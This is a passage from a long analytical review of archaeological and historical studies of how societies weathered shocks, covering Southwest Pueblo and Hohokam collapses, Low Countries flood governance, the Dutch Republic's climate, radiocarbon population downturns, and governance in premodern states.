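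The other ten variables measure three aspects of rigidity. The first is integration, or how much people depended on one another. One proxy is the share of people living in settlements of 50 or more, which was over 90% for the Hohokam, about 50% for the Mimbres and about 30% at Mesa Verde. The second is hierarchy. Among the Hohokam, walls often enclosed the ritual platforms and some households but left many more households outside, and certain people had richer graves. The third is conformity, judged by how uniform the pottery and houses were. Mimbres families lived in many kinds of dwelling, while Mesa Verde builders repeated one basic plan in settlements of every size.

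| | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the core area | 2,700 | 15,000–19,500 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Average rigidity rank | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average severity rank | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The three societies fall in the predicted order, but there are only six possible orders, so this would happen by chance one time in six.

The gap in severity between Mesa Verde and the Hohokam also depends on which variables are counted. Three of the severity variables have no score for the Hohokam. On the seven scored for all three societies, the averages are 2.3 for Mesa Verde and 2.4 for the Hohokam. One of those seven is the number of people affected, and without it Mesa Verde comes out slightly worse. In *The human experience of social transformation*, Hegmon and Peeples later coded the same endings for declines in seven kinds of security, such as food, personal safety and community,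 each on a scale from 0 to 1. The totals are 5.25 for Mesa Verde, 5.0 for the Hohokam and 2.0 for the Mimbres. The reliable finding is therefore that the Mimbres had a much milder ending than the other two.

"Milder" here means that people suffered less. The later study codes the end of the Mimbres villages as bringing little hunger and no rise in violence. But it also codes a complete breakdown of institutions and a heavy loss of population, so this was still a collapse by any reasonable definition.

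The Mimbres were also by far the smallest of the three societies, which could explain much of the difference in outcomes. A few thousand people can rearrange their lives more easily than 20,000 who share a canal system. Size also affects the rigidity scores, since the average population of a settlement is one of the ten variables. The Hohokam ranked highest on all seven measures of integration and hierarchy, but they scored about the same as the Mimbres on conformity, the category closest to suppressed innovation. Their ending may have been so bad because of crowding or unequal power rather than a refusal to try new things.

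The archaeologists also knew how each society had ended when they judged how rigid it was, so hindsight may have influenced their judgements, some of which could have gone another way. They treated a society with no large public buildings as weakly integrated, but among societies that had such buildings, they took fewer per settlement as a sign of stronger integration. This is defensible, because a building that serves several villages may tie them together. But a coder who had never heard of the Hohokam might well have taken few public buildings as a sign of weak integration.

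A later project partly fixed this. In *Climate challenges, vulnerabilities, and food security*, Nelson, Ingram and colleagues (2016) scored how vulnerable seven areas of the Southwest and the North Atlantic each were to food shortage before a rare climate shock, then looked at what followed. Hegmon and Peeples cite research on some of these cases that linked high vulnerability to major social change. This is useful evidence about vulnerability, but a society can be short of food without being rigid.

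### Slower recovery in the tree-cutting record

Another way to avoid hindsight is to look for signs that a society was becoming fragile before it changed. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) looked for these signs in yearly counts of the trees that Pueblo builders felled over eight centuries. They reasoned that a system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

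Suppose a bad harvest leads people to fell ten fewer trees than usual. In a robust society, a fifth of the shortfall might carry over from each year to the next, so it shrinks from 10 to 2 to 0.4. In a fragile one, four-fifths might carry over, so it shrinks only from 10 to 8 to 6.4. Each year in the fragile society is therefore much more like the year before. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each year's value and the previous year's, measures this similarity and would be about 0.2 in the robust society and 0.8 in the fragile one. Swings are also larger in the fragile society, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. With identical disturbances, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) would be about 2.7 times as large.

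Archaeologists divide the Pueblo past from about 500 to 1300 into four periods, called Basketmaker III and Pueblo I, II and III. Each ended with a slump in building and a change in houses, pottery and settlements. Scheffer and his colleagues split the last period in two at 1217, when building suddenly dropped, which gave them five periods. For each one, they subtracted the long-term trend, calculated the autocorrelation in a moving window, usually of 60 years, and checked whether it rose toward the end. They then made 1,000 randomised versions of each series to see how often chance would produce such a steady rise.

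Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the ends of Basketmaker III, Pueblo I, Pueblo II and early Pueblo III. Chance alone would rarely produce such rises across the whole set (p = 0.0038). Late Pueblo III, which ended when the farmers left the Mesa Verde region for good, showed no clear trend. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that this last departure had mainly external causes, including drought and pressure from other groups. They allow that the series may be too short to show a trend, since they had to cut the window to 20 years.

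This matters for the rigidity argument because both teams examined the departure from Mesa Verde. Hegmon and her co-workers found growing rigidity there, while Scheffer and his found no sign of growing fragility. Even the four positive results are not direct evidence of rigid institutions. Autocorrelation would also have risen if people had kept doing what they did the year before, whatever the weather. Scheffer and his co-workers found little evidence for this, because the variance rose as well and tree-cutting in most periods increasingly followed the conditions for maize. They think it more likely that growing villages brought longer walks to the fields, food shortages, inequality and violence, and that the sunk-cost effect then delayed the break.

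Tree-cutting is also a very indirect measure of how people felt about their society. In a Santa Fe Institute account of the research, Tim Kohler, one of the study's authors, compares the record to a "social thermometer", but the record has known faults. Nash (2023) criticises the large compilation of tree-ring dates behind the study, and repeats an older warning that the dated sites are not a representative sample of all Pueblo sites. The growth of the villages could also produce the signal by itself. When only a few beams survive from each year, random variation in the counts hides any connection between one year and the next. As building increases, the connection becomes easier to see, so autocorrelation can rise even in a healthy society. Every stretch tested also ended in a slump, so we can't learn from the results how often the same warning appears without a slump following. The study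 is good evidence that trouble often built up before these changes, but weak evidence about what kind of trouble it was.

### Somewhere to go

In both the Mimbres and Mesa Verde regions, people adapted largely by leaving. Some Mimbres families moved only a short distance, into formerly temporary houses beside their fields, and people were living in many of the old villages again within 50 to 100 years. Thousands of people from Mesa Verde went much further, to the northern Rio Grande in New Mexico. There they built villages around plazas and adopted new forms of religion, and food shortages no longer coincided with violence as they had before. Mesa Verde's political order had collapsed, but those who got away showed transformative resilience.

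Migration of this kind requires free land or neighbours willing to make room, and it would not be possible in a shock that struck everywhere at once. The Mimbres had plenty of space, with fewer than 1.5 people per square kilometre in their core area, compared with at least 8 in the Mesa Verde core and 5 to 7.5 in the Hohokam core. The people of Mesa Verde seem to have had contacts in the places they moved to. Hegmon and colleagues suggest that these contacts allowed them to escape even though their society had become more rigid, and that the Hohokam stayed partly because they had lost theirs. The researchers count isolation as a cause of rigidity, but isolation could also have made the outcome worse directly, because people with nowhere to go suffer more from the same flood, however flexible their institutions are.

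## Storm floods and cooling in the Low Countries

Like the Hohokam, the people of the medieval Low Countries (roughly today's Netherlands and Belgium) came to depend on waterworks they could not easily give up. Around the year 1000 they began to drain their coastal wetlands. Drained land sinks, so they built dikes. The dikes also kept out the silt that floods used to leave behind, so later generations had to build higher. In *Disaster Responses*, a chapter of *Disasters and History*, van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues (2020) call this a technological lock-in.

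Unlike the Hohokam, the people of the Low Countries left account books. The oldest continuous series of accounts for flood protection begin in the late thirteenth century, and historians can also use tax registers, lawsuits, minutes of meetings and burial registers. They can therefore often find out who decided to repair a dike, who paid for it and who drowned, which archaeologists can rarely learn from a ruined canal.

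Written records are misleading in other ways. Another chapter of the book, *History as a Laboratory* (van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues, 2020), points out that people exaggerated their losses when they wanted tax relief, and that city governments played down epidemics to protect trade. One chronicler put the death toll of the 1570 flood at 400,000, far more people than lived on that coast. Land registers also omit people without land, who were often in the most danger.

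### Who kept up the dikes, and who decided

Local water boards made the rules for dikes and drainage, raised the money and chose what to build. Some served one village and others twenty or more. Central governments had little influence over them before 1800. Upkeep cost between 5% and more than 30% of the yearly income from land.

The boards divided dike maintenance in two main ways. In the older system, each farmer maintained a stretch of dike in proportion to the size of the farm. In a polder (a piece of land enclosed by dikes) of 1,000 hectares with 5 kilometres of dike, a farmer with 10 hectares would maintain 50 metres, or 5 metres per hectare. If that farmer gave up and left, someone else would have to take on those 50 metres. In the newer system, the board charged a tax per hectare and hired labourers. The tax raised money quickly after a flood and suited owners who lived in distant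 towns, but it was hard on peasants who could do the work but had little cash.

A say in decisions also came with land. Along the Wadden Sea, the shallow coastal water that stretches from the northern Netherlands to Denmark, medieval villages rotated their offices, including those for water management, among long-established farms. This was more inclusive than rule by a lord, but cottagers and newcomers never got a turn. Soens (2018), in *Resilient Societies, Vulnerable People*, describes how a new rural gentry later took over more and more of these offices, while ordinary farmers still had to maintain their stretches of dike.

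### Ten periods in three regions

*Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* (van Bavel, Curtis and Soens, 2018) compares three regions between 1250 and 1800 to find out how inequality affected flood protection. It measures inequality by how land was distributed among owners and among users. It counts a flood as severe if the flood killed more than 500 people in a region or a fifth of the people in one place, or if it heavily damaged land and equipment.

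| Region and period | Distribution of land | Water management | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Flanders, 1250–1350 | Becoming unequal | Reformed | Mild |
| Coastal Flanders, 1350–1425 | Use becoming more equal | Unchanged | Frequent, severe |
| Coastal Flanders, 1425–1570 | Becoming unequal | Slightly changed | Frequent, mild |
| Guelders, 1400–1440 | Unequal ownership, fairly equal use | Reformed | Frequent, severe |
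| Guelders, 1440–1520 | Stable | Unchanged | Rare, mild |
| Guelders, 1520–1560 | Use becoming unequal | Unchanged | Frequent, mild |
| Guelders, 1560–1700 | Very unequal | Hardly changed | Frequent, severe |
| Northern Groningen, 1500–1635 | Fairly equal | Unchanged | Frequent, mild |
| Northern Groningen, 1635–1725 | Becoming unequal | Unchanged | Rare, severe |
| Northern Groningen, after 1725 | Very unequal | Reformed | Rare, mild |

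In coastal Flanders, abbeys, nobles and townspeople bought out many peasants in the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries. The 172 owners of one polder sold all of it to a single abbey. The water boards switched from labour duties to a money tax, which suited the new owners, and after a great storm in 1334 they repaired the damage quickly. Then the Black Death killed so many workers that wages rose sharply. Peasants still owned more than half the land, and they struggled to pay a cash tax for expensive labourers while grain was cheap. Van Bavel and his colleagues think the boards should have gone back to labour duties, but the peasants lacked the influence to make this happen. By 1408 the sea and drifting sand had taken about 3,000 hectares.

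In Guelders, an inland region crossed by three large rivers, nobles and religious houses always owned about four-fifths of the land. Until about 1520 they leased much of it to family farmers. Then a few big tenants pushed out many of the others, and the Gini coefficient for leased land in the west of the region rose from 0.74 in 1456 to 0.85 in 1550. The large landowners controlled spending. They put the money into mills, which drained the fields and raised yields, and neglected the dikes. The region had ten damaging floods in 40 years, after five minor ones in the previous 80.

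Van Bavel and colleagues conclude that equal and unequal societies could both cope with floods if their institutions suited the way land was distributed. Societies coped badly when the institutions or the distribution of land changed without the other. The table mostly supports this conclusion. Severe floods occurred in four of the ten periods, and in three of those the rules dated from an earlier distribution of land. The level of inequality predicts flood severity much less well, since Flanders had its severe floods while land use was becoming more equal, and the floods in Groningen became mild when inequality was at its highest.

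Two of the ten periods fit the pattern less well, which matters a good deal in such a small sample. Guelders had severe floods just after a reform. The historians attribute them to early problems with the new system, partly because it worked well later. In Flanders after 1425, landlords took over the boards and cut spending without much reform, yet the region lost little land permanently for most of the period. The researchers also already knew the outcomes when they judged whether institutions suited their society, as in the study of rigidity in the Southwest.

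### Northern Groningen, where the owners stopped paying

At the start of the seventeenth century, most farmers in northern Groningen, on the Wadden Sea, still seem to have owned their land, and each maintained a stretch of dike. This arrangement worked well. The flood of 1570 killed many people elsewhere around the North Sea but apparently few here. The flood of 1634 devastated the coast further east but left no trace in the few burial registers that survive from these villages.

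Over the following decades, institutions and wealthy residents of the city of Groningen acquired much of the land. The Gini for land use rose from 0.59 in 1630 to about 0.7 in 1721, and by 1755 farmers in Hunsingo, one of the region's two districts, owned only 24% of the land. Many of them now held their farms on hereditary leases with fixed rents, and the tenant alone was responsible for the dike. Soens argues that this removed the owners' reason to help. If stronger dikes raised a farm's income, a landlord could claim some of the gain by raising the rent when a short lease ended, but under a fixed rent the tenant kept all of it.

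The tenants had an incentive to maintain the dikes but couldn't afford to. Farm prices fell after 1650, and so many smallholders gave up that some of the remaining farmers had to maintain ten or more sections of dike. The city and the administration of the surrounding countryside could have helped, but they were old rivals, and each cited past customs to argue that the other should pay.

In 1686 a storm flood killed about 1,600 people in the province. The village of Termunten, which normally buried about 25 people a year, buried 223, perhaps 40% of its population. A report the next year described the dikes as precarious, but nobody reformed the system. At Christmas 1717 another flood killed about 2,300 people in the province, and the authorities still insisted that each farmer repair his own section of dike.

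Change came slowly after that, mainly from about 1750, when farm prices rose. Because their rents were fixed, the tenants kept the extra income. They grew rich enough to invest in the dikes and powerful enough to demand a part in running them. Groningen became safer because the people now in control had a lot to lose if the dikes broke. Greater equality can't have been the cause, since by then Groningen was becoming a society of gentleman farmers and almost landless labourers.

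### Prices, leases and storms

Farm prices explain much of this history without reference to inequality. The dikes decayed when farming paid badly and improved when it paid well, under much the same leases. But prices explain only why the tenants ran out of money, not why the wealthy owners didn't pay when they still could have.

In the southwest of the Netherlands, by comparison, landlords more often let land on short leases and had more reason to protect it. A flood there in 1682 killed about 70 people, according to local sources. This suggests that the type of lease mattered more than how much land the rich owned. However, one flood in each place is weak evidence, since the storms may have differed in strength.

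Storms are also the hardest explanation to rule out, because Groningen's bad period is based on just two of them. Soens cites a reconstruction for the Flemish and Zeeland coast between 1390 and 1725 that found stormy spells but no long-term trend. This is evidence against a general rise in storms, but it can't establish how strong the wind was during the two Groningen storms.

The history of drifting sand in the Campine, a sandy region in the south of the Low Countries, supports the idea that shared interests matter. The sand threatened fields and villages. Small peasants, large farmers and lords all relied on the common heaths, and together they kept the sand under control through the late Middle Ages. In their chapter on responses, van Bavel and colleagues conclude that low inequality helps but does not guarantee success, and that a balance of power and shared interests seem to have been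 essential. This is close to Peregrine's idea about ties between groups, but here people cooperated because they stood to lose the same thing, whether or not they trusted one another.

### The coast recovered, and the cottagers drowned

The economy and institutions of the Groningen coast survived the flood of 1717 quite well. New tenants replaced the bankrupt ones, few large farmers expanded, and the farming depression had begun decades before the flood. The longer record of the Flemish village of Heist is similar. Historians can follow church income from its grain harvests from the 1280s to the 1790s. This income fell sharply in eleven years that also had floods, but the drop lasted more than a year in only three episodes, and wars did far more lasting damage.

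The recovery looks different in Uithuizermeeden, a Groningen village where the flood of 1717 killed roughly one person in five. Soens matched a list of each household's losses with a tax register from 1721. The 29 households that farmed more than 25 hectares lost six people and 290 cattle. Another 88 households, which had suffered 163 of the 209 deaths, had disappeared from the village by 1721. They had lost few cattle per household, so most had probably been poor.

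A historian who overlooked the households that disappeared could easily underestimate the flood's danger to small farmers. The flood had killed only two people from the smallest farms still in the village in 1721, but those who remained were mostly the lucky ones.

The pattern was much the same in the 1570 flood at Esens, on the German coast. Among the poorest quarter of households, measured by cattle, 54% lost at least one person, compared with 5% among the richest quarter. Large farmers tended to live in solid houses on higher ground, while labourers often lived in low-lying places or in houses dug into the slope of a dike. The farmers of Esens owned their land and had a voice in representative bodies, but this wide participation among farmers did not keep the cottagers safe. Van Bavel and colleagues also cite a study of 57 countries between 1980 and 2002, in which natural disasters killed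 fewer people in more equal and more democratic countries, even after allowing for national wealth.

Van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Classifications and Concepts*, a chapter of *Disasters and History*, that a highly resilient system can contain very vulnerable groups and may even owe some of its resilience to their vulnerability. Soens suggests one way this could happen. In an unequal society, a small elite owns most of the buildings, equipment and livestock and can afford to protect them, so production restarts quickly even if many labourers have died.

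The same chapter also warns that if adaptive and transformative resilience both count as success, only complete collapse, which is rare, counts as failure. Soens would instead call a society resilient only if it protects its people from harm. This definition takes the victims into account, but it makes it harder to describe a case like Groningen, where institutions survived while people died.

The claim that these societies never collapsed holds for the wider region but not for every community in it. The flood of 1634 killed perhaps two-thirds of the inhabitants of Strand, an island off the coast of Schleswig, and the survivors largely abandoned it.

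### The Dutch Republic in the cold

Groningen belonged to the Dutch Republic, which is usually considered a great success of the period. The seventeenth century was the coldest of the Little Ice Age, and in its coldest phases much of the Northern Hemisphere was nearly 1 °C colder than the late twentieth-century average. Yet the Republic's population and trade grew rapidly. In *Climate Change, Water, and the Golden Age of the Dutch Republic* (EuropeNow, 2018), the historian Dagomar Degroot argues that the cold did the Dutch more good than harm.

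Some of the benefits were military. During the revolt against Spain, the rebels opened sluices to flood the land around besieged cities, and some of these floods would have failed without persistent rain. In sea battles, the upwind fleet could choose when to attack. The English usually came from the west, so westerly winds helped them win the war that began in 1652. As the climate cooled, easterly winds became more common, and the Dutch won repeatedly in the next two wars, though they also had better ships and tactics by then.

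The cold also created opportunities for trade and fishing. Herring moved from the Baltic into the North Sea, where Dutch crews could process them on large factory ships. Sea ice closed the Arctic bays where Dutch whalers had worked from the shore, so the whalers reinforced their ships' hulls and hunted in open water. Amsterdam merchants stored Baltic grain and sold it at a profit wherever harvests failed.

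Other habits and institutions protected people at home. City dwellers ate fish and dairy products as well as grain, so one bad harvest rarely caused famine. City charities fed the poor. Travellers could use sailing boats, horse-drawn barges, wagons or sleds, at least one of which worked in almost any weather. Brewers' guilds paid for horse-drawn icebreakers to keep the waterways open.

Some of the harm fell on people outside the Republic. Buyers in hungry regions paid high prices for Dutch grain, although they might have been hungrier without it. The worst harm was in Africa, where the Dutch West India Company bought captives and shipped thousands of them to the Americas. Degroot thinks that droughts and torrential rains probably weakened African states and drove refugees into the hands of slave-trading kings, but he cautions that the climate evidence is still developing. He also doubts that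 the slave trade helped the Republic cope with the cold very much, since the Republic had begun to prosper before the company existed.

Degroot argues that wealth alone does not explain the Republic's success, because the Dutch grew rich from activities that either gained from the cold or could adapt to it quickly. This is persuasive about how they first became rich, but it probably understates how much money helped afterwards, when it paid for full warehouses and generous charities. Luck clearly mattered too, because the Dutch had no control over the movement of the herring or the change in the wind. The Republic is weaker evidence for inclusive governance because, although it had no king, a fairly small group of wealthy families ran most of its towns.

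A simpler possibility is that the cold made little difference to the Republic. Degroot accepts that many of the forces behind its rise would have operated without a Little Ice Age. *Little Ice Age Lessons* also describes an unpublished test in which Degroot and a climate scientist looked for links between weather and staple crop prices in China, India and several parts of Europe, including the Republic. They found no correlation between prices and temperature, and rain or drought mattered only in a few extreme years. If cold summers barely affected staple prices even in countries that historians describe as victims of the cold, the Dutch had less to overcome than it seems. But prices are only a rough guide to harvests, and trade between regions may have kept prices steady.

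## Repeated population downturns in sixteen regions

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to find out whether disasters usually prepare a society for later ones. It compares 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics over as much as 30,000 years, and concludes that populations that suffered downturns more often fell less in later ones and recovered better. Floods on the coast of Peru seem to have helped in this way, since farmers there responded by building better systems. But one disaster does not always prepare a society for the next. The sea flooded Groningen in 1686, for example, and again, with more deaths, in 1717.

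The researchers recorded how people got their food but not how they governed themselves, so their results can't show whether inclusive governance helped. They suggest that some societies come through shocks because earlier shocks gave them practice.

### From dated samples to a population curve

The study estimates population from about 40,000 radiocarbon dates. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied over time, so researchers must first calibrate each laboratory measurement, converting it into calendar years. This gives each sample a range of possible years, with a probability for each year. The researchers then add up the probabilities from all the samples, year by year.

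Suppose a piece of charcoal is equally likely to date from any year between 1100 and 1000 BC, and a seed from any year between 1050 and 950 BC. Each adds 0.01 to every year in its range. The total is 0.02 between 1050 and 1000 BC, where the ranges overlap, and 0.01 on either side. With thousands of samples, the totals form a curve whose height stands for relative population size.

Riris and his co-workers pooled similar dates from the same site, as is usual, and fitted a model of steady exponential growth to each region. They then simulated each model 1,000 times, using as many dates as the region had. The simulations gave a band that should contain the region's actual curve about 90% of the time if growth was steady. They counted a downturn wherever the actual curve stayed below the band for more than ten years, and found 154 downturns, with a median of 8.5 per region.

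The researchers therefore counted falls in population rather than shocks, so if a village survived a severe drought without losing anyone, the drought is not in the data. They found no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns, and attributed 48 of the rest to the environment, most often to dry conditions. They left out regions for which earlier studies had reported no downturn, although people there may have coped best.

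### Measuring the fall and the recovery

The study scores each downturn on two measures. Riris and de Souza (2021) had borrowed both from ecology and tried them out on the forests of eastern Brazil in *Formal Tests for Resistance-Resilience in Archaeological Time Series*. The first, resistance, is how well a population avoided falling. The researchers call the second resilience, but it covers only how far the population had recovered by the end of the downturn, so "recovery" is a clearer name.

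Both depend on the height of the curve at the start of the downturn (S), the drop from there to the lowest point (F), and the gap between the starting height and the height at the end (G):

- Resistance = 1 − 2F / (S + F)
- Recovery = 2F / (F + G) − 1

If a valley's population curve starts at 100, falls to 60 and climbs back to 90 by the end of the downturn, F is 40 and G is 10. Resistance is 1 − 80/140, or 0.43, and recovery is 80/50 − 1, or 0.60. Resistance ranges from 0 for a population that vanished to 1 for one that never fell. Recovery is 1 if the curve returns exactly to its starting height and 0 if it stays at its lowest point.

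The recovery score is flawed because G is the size of the gap in either direction. If the curve falls from 100 to 90 and then rises to 120, recovery is −0.33, lower than the score for no recovery. This can happen during a "downturn" because the band rises with expected growth, so even a growing population can fall below it. In Korea, the central plains of China and the Caribbean, 11 downturns, or 39% of the total there, had negative scores. Riris and colleagues recognise that people in these regions recovered faster than usual, but they still treat the scores as low in their statistical models.

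### How far populations fell, and what predicted it

The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. In about a third of downturns, the curve fell by more than half. In 86%, it ended below its starting height, but the median recovery score was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78% of the loss. Neither the depth of the fall nor the recovery score differed significantly between environmental, cultural, mixed and unexplained downturns.

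The researchers then looked for variables that predicted the two scores, allowing each region its own average level. Only the frequency of downturns improved the predictions enough to stay in the final models. It accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in recovery (p < 0.001 for both).

Each downturn's "frequency" score is its number in the region's sequence divided by its own length, expressed per thousand years and converted to a logarithm. Before the logarithm, a region's fifth downturn scores 100 if it lasts 50 years but 10 if it lasts 500, although the people had the same number of earlier downturns to learn from. A region's first downturn scores 50 if it lasts 20 years. The results are therefore less impressive than they would be if frequency measured how often a population had been through a downturn.

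The published figures fit this definition. The Cape region of South Africa had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, or about 1.7 per thousand years. Its median score of 2.41 corresponds to about 11 per thousand years if the logarithm is natural, or about 257 if it is base 10.

So the resistance score depends heavily on how short a downturn was. Lengths range from just over 10 years to more than 2,000, while the sequence number in the Cape region only goes from 1 to 17. A population that declines for 30 years will usually fall less than one that declines for 300, so short downturns should have high resistance whether or not people have learned anything. Length could also distort the recovery score, because a long downturn gives a growing population more time to rise far above its starting level, which lowers the score. The final models have no separate term for length to correct for these effects.

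Practice may still have helped, but the main correlation is poor evidence that it did. A better test would count the downturns in, say, the previous thousand years and compare only later downturns of similar length. The data and code are public, so other researchers could run this test.

### Why farmers and herders had more downturns

Farming populations, with or without herds, had significantly higher frequency scores than most others. This may be because one drought or bad growing season can mean immediate famine for people who depend on crops or herds, as Riris suggests in Live Science's *30,000 years of history reveals that hard times boost human societies' resilience*. Foragers can more easily switch to another food or move on.

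The study also concludes that farmers and herders were more resilient overall. They may well have recovered faster, since farming populations tended to grow more quickly. However, the study's evidence for their greater resilience is indirect. Farming was associated with higher frequency scores, which were associated with better recovery, but land use itself did not improve the predictions enough to stay in the recovery model.

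The frequency score also makes farmers look more exposed than they may have been, because farming usually came late in a region's sequence. If a region had ten downturns of exactly 100 years each and people took up farming after the fifth, the foragers' downturns would score 10 to 50 before the logarithm and the farmers' would score 60 to 100, even if downturns came no more often under farming than before. *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* (Roe and Hinz 2024) treats it as an open question whether boom and bust was built into early farming or depended on other conditions.

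### Learning, selection or better tools

If populations did get better at coping, Riris and his co-workers favour learning as the explanation. In a bad decade people find out which wild foods, fields and neighbours they can rely on, and they teach their children. Hard times may also push people to cooperate more closely or to build things they had managed without, such as stores and canals.

Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone learning. Suppose half the villages in a valley store enough grain for two years and half store enough for one. After a two-year drought, only the first half are left. The valley as a whole now copes better with drought, although no village has changed its habits. Riris told Live Science that the winners in a crisis are either "just lucky" or have some useful practice or institution that they pass on. Luck isn't passed on, so villages that survived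 only because a storm missed them should do no better next time.

The radiocarbon curves can't separate these explanations, as the researchers acknowledge, because all of them except luck predict a smaller fall in the next downturn. Excavations could help separate learning from selection by showing whether new practices appeared in the same villages after a crisis or whether the surviving villages already had the useful ones. Dated granaries and canals would show whether people built them in response to a downturn. The researchers did record whether cultural change accompanied each downturn, but this did not improve the predictions enough to stay in the main models. This is weak evidence against learning, because a change made during one downturn might only help in the next.

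A population curve can also rise because newcomers have moved in. If everyone leaves a valley and strangers settle there a century later, the valley's population has recovered even though the original society hasn't.

The researchers also point to a parallel in ecology. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, found that forests regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent over the long term. Other ecologists have found that recovery slows as disturbance increases, and they treat slower recovery as a warning that a system is losing resilience. Scheffer and his colleagues looked for the same signal in the Pueblo tree-cutting record. Cole and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because recent human damage has little in common with the natural disturbances that forests have adapted to.

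The same could be true of people. Experience with one kind of trouble may help little against another, and can make its effects worse. The Norse in Greenland turned to eating mostly seafood, which protected them when crops failed but made them more vulnerable to the longer cooling of the North Atlantic. The Hohokam canals involved a similar trade-off.

### Missing samples and false dips

Using the number of radiocarbon dates to estimate population requires many assumptions. In *Challenges in sample processing within radiocarbon dating* (2020), Becerra-Valdivia, Leal-Cervantes and colleagues list 14, including that every sample contains enough of its original carbon to be measured. They found that about a tenth of the sites in the Oxford radiocarbon laboratory's database had no date, mainly because too little carbon was left. In one project in Spain and Portugal, about 50% of the tested bones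 from the cooler north were suitable for dating, compared with about 12% of those from the south.

Steady differences of this kind matter less here than changes within a region, because the study compares each region with its own past. The researchers linked 20 of the downturns to changes in how people moved around, and people who move camp more or less often may leave a different number of datable hearths even if the population stays the same. Older material has also had longer to decay, so early periods usually have fewer dates and noisier curves. This makes random dips proportionally deeper in the early downturns, which makes it look as if populations became tougher with experience.

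Some downturns are probably not real. Even if a region had grown steadily, chance alone would put its curve below the band about 5% of the time, or for some 500 years in a record of 10,000. These false dips would tend to be short and shallow and to end near where they began, so they would score high on frequency, resistance and recovery, which is the reported pattern. The risk is greatest where there are few dates. The smallest regional sample has 272 (Riris 2024, *Reporting Summary*), or about seven per century if spread over 4,000 years.

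Calibration adds another distortion. Samples from between about 800 and 400 BC give nearly the same measurement, so laboratories can hardly tell them apart. The summed curve therefore goes flat for centuries, whatever the population was doing. The researchers put their simulated dates through the same conversion, which guards well against mistaking such a stretch for a downturn, but they read the depth of each fall directly from the distorted curve. They argue that this adds random error rather than bias, which is reasonable for the scores. But these errors are worst over periods shorter than about 500 years, and most of the downturns were that short. Newer methods may help, and *Beyond the Sum* (Hanna 2025) recommends one that treats dates as counts of events instead of adding up their probabilities.

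### What a century-long average leaves out

Even a perfect curve would show little about how people lived through a crisis. Suppose a famine halves a population for 20 years, and it then recovers to its old size. If each radiocarbon date is spread evenly over a century, the curve dips by only about 10%. A generation's terrible suffering could therefore appear in the curve as a minor setback, or as a dip too small to count.

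Recovery over such periods is also a weak kind of success. In The New York Times (2024), Riris was reluctant to draw advice from the results, since people facing a 500-year collapse would take little comfort in knowing it could have lasted 1,000. The historian John Haldon, who was not involved, accepted that societies might behave this way over very long periods but said "it's not going to help us at present".

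Regional averages also hide differences between places. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* uses radiocarbon dates to track population before and after a huge eruption about 7,250 years ago. Growth rates afterwards varied widely across Japan. On Kyushu, the main island nearest the volcano, the population may already have been shrinking before the eruption, though the estimates are very uncertain. A single curve for the whole country would have missed this and might have led researchers to blame the volcano for a decline that may have started earlier.

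## Thirty premodern states and how they fell

The anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher studied how 30 premodern states, from classical Athens to nineteenth-century African kingdoms, treated their people and funded themselves. They relied mostly on written histories and ethnographies for this information, which radiocarbon dates can't provide. *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton, Feinman and colleagues, 2020) then compared how these states ended and found that the well-governed ones lasted about as long as the autocratic ones but collapsed more severely. Of the results so far, this is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that inclusive governance makes societies resilient.

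### Taxes in return for services

The study builds on collective action theory, which concerns how people cooperate when each would gain by leaving the work to others. The political scientist Margaret Levi applied the theory to taxation in the 1980s, and Blanton and Fargher tested it on their 30 states in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* (2009).

Suppose a king gets nearly all his income from 50,000 farming households. Each household does best if everyone else pays for the roads and granaries while it hides its own grain. The king could send soldiers to search every barn, but supporting them would use up much of what they found. Collecting tax is much cheaper if most households pay willingly. They will do this only while they believe that the king will spend the tax on things they need and that their neighbours are paying too. The king therefore has good reason to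 build roads, spread the tax fairly, punish cheats and corrupt officials, and listen to complaints. He also has to accept limits on his power, because otherwise households have little reason to trust his promises.

A king who owns silver mines or controls the ivory trade doesn't need this bargain. He can pay his guards without the farmers' help, so the farmers have little to bargain with. Blanton and Fargher call this kind of income external revenue, even if the mine is next to the palace, because the king controls it without broad cooperation. Under joint production, by contrast, a state's own people provide most of its taxes, labour and military service. The theory predicts that joint production leads to good government, even without kind rulers or elections.

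Good government in this sense can be quite intrusive. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith points out in *Why haven't you read Blanton & Fargher (2008)?* (Publishing Archaeology, 2014) that the despots in the sample generally left their subjects alone and taxed them fairly lightly, while the better-governed states taxed people more heavily, counted and measured them, and made taxes harder to avoid.

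### How the states scored

Blanton and Fargher spent nearly a year looking for states with good enough records. Each state had to have at least three levels of administration, and they excluded any that European colonisers had heavily restructured. They scored each state as it was during a focal period, a well-documented stretch without major policy changes.

The total score combines three scales. Ten items cover public goods such as roads, water supply, public safety and food relief. Five cover the administration, including whether people could appeal against decisions and whether officials received salaries. Six cover control over the ruler, including whether anyone could reprimand or remove him. The coders scored each item from 1 to 3. They scored roads separately near the capital, near the borders and in between, so a state with good roads only near the capital would get a 3 and two 1s.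 Totals could range from 21 to 63, and the actual scores ranged from 23.5 for Bakitara, a kingdom in what is now Uganda, to 52 for Athens.

The 14 states that relied mainly on external revenue average 29.9 points, while the 16 that got at least about half their revenue from their own people average 42.5. Blanton and colleagues report that so large a difference between states with and without joint production would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

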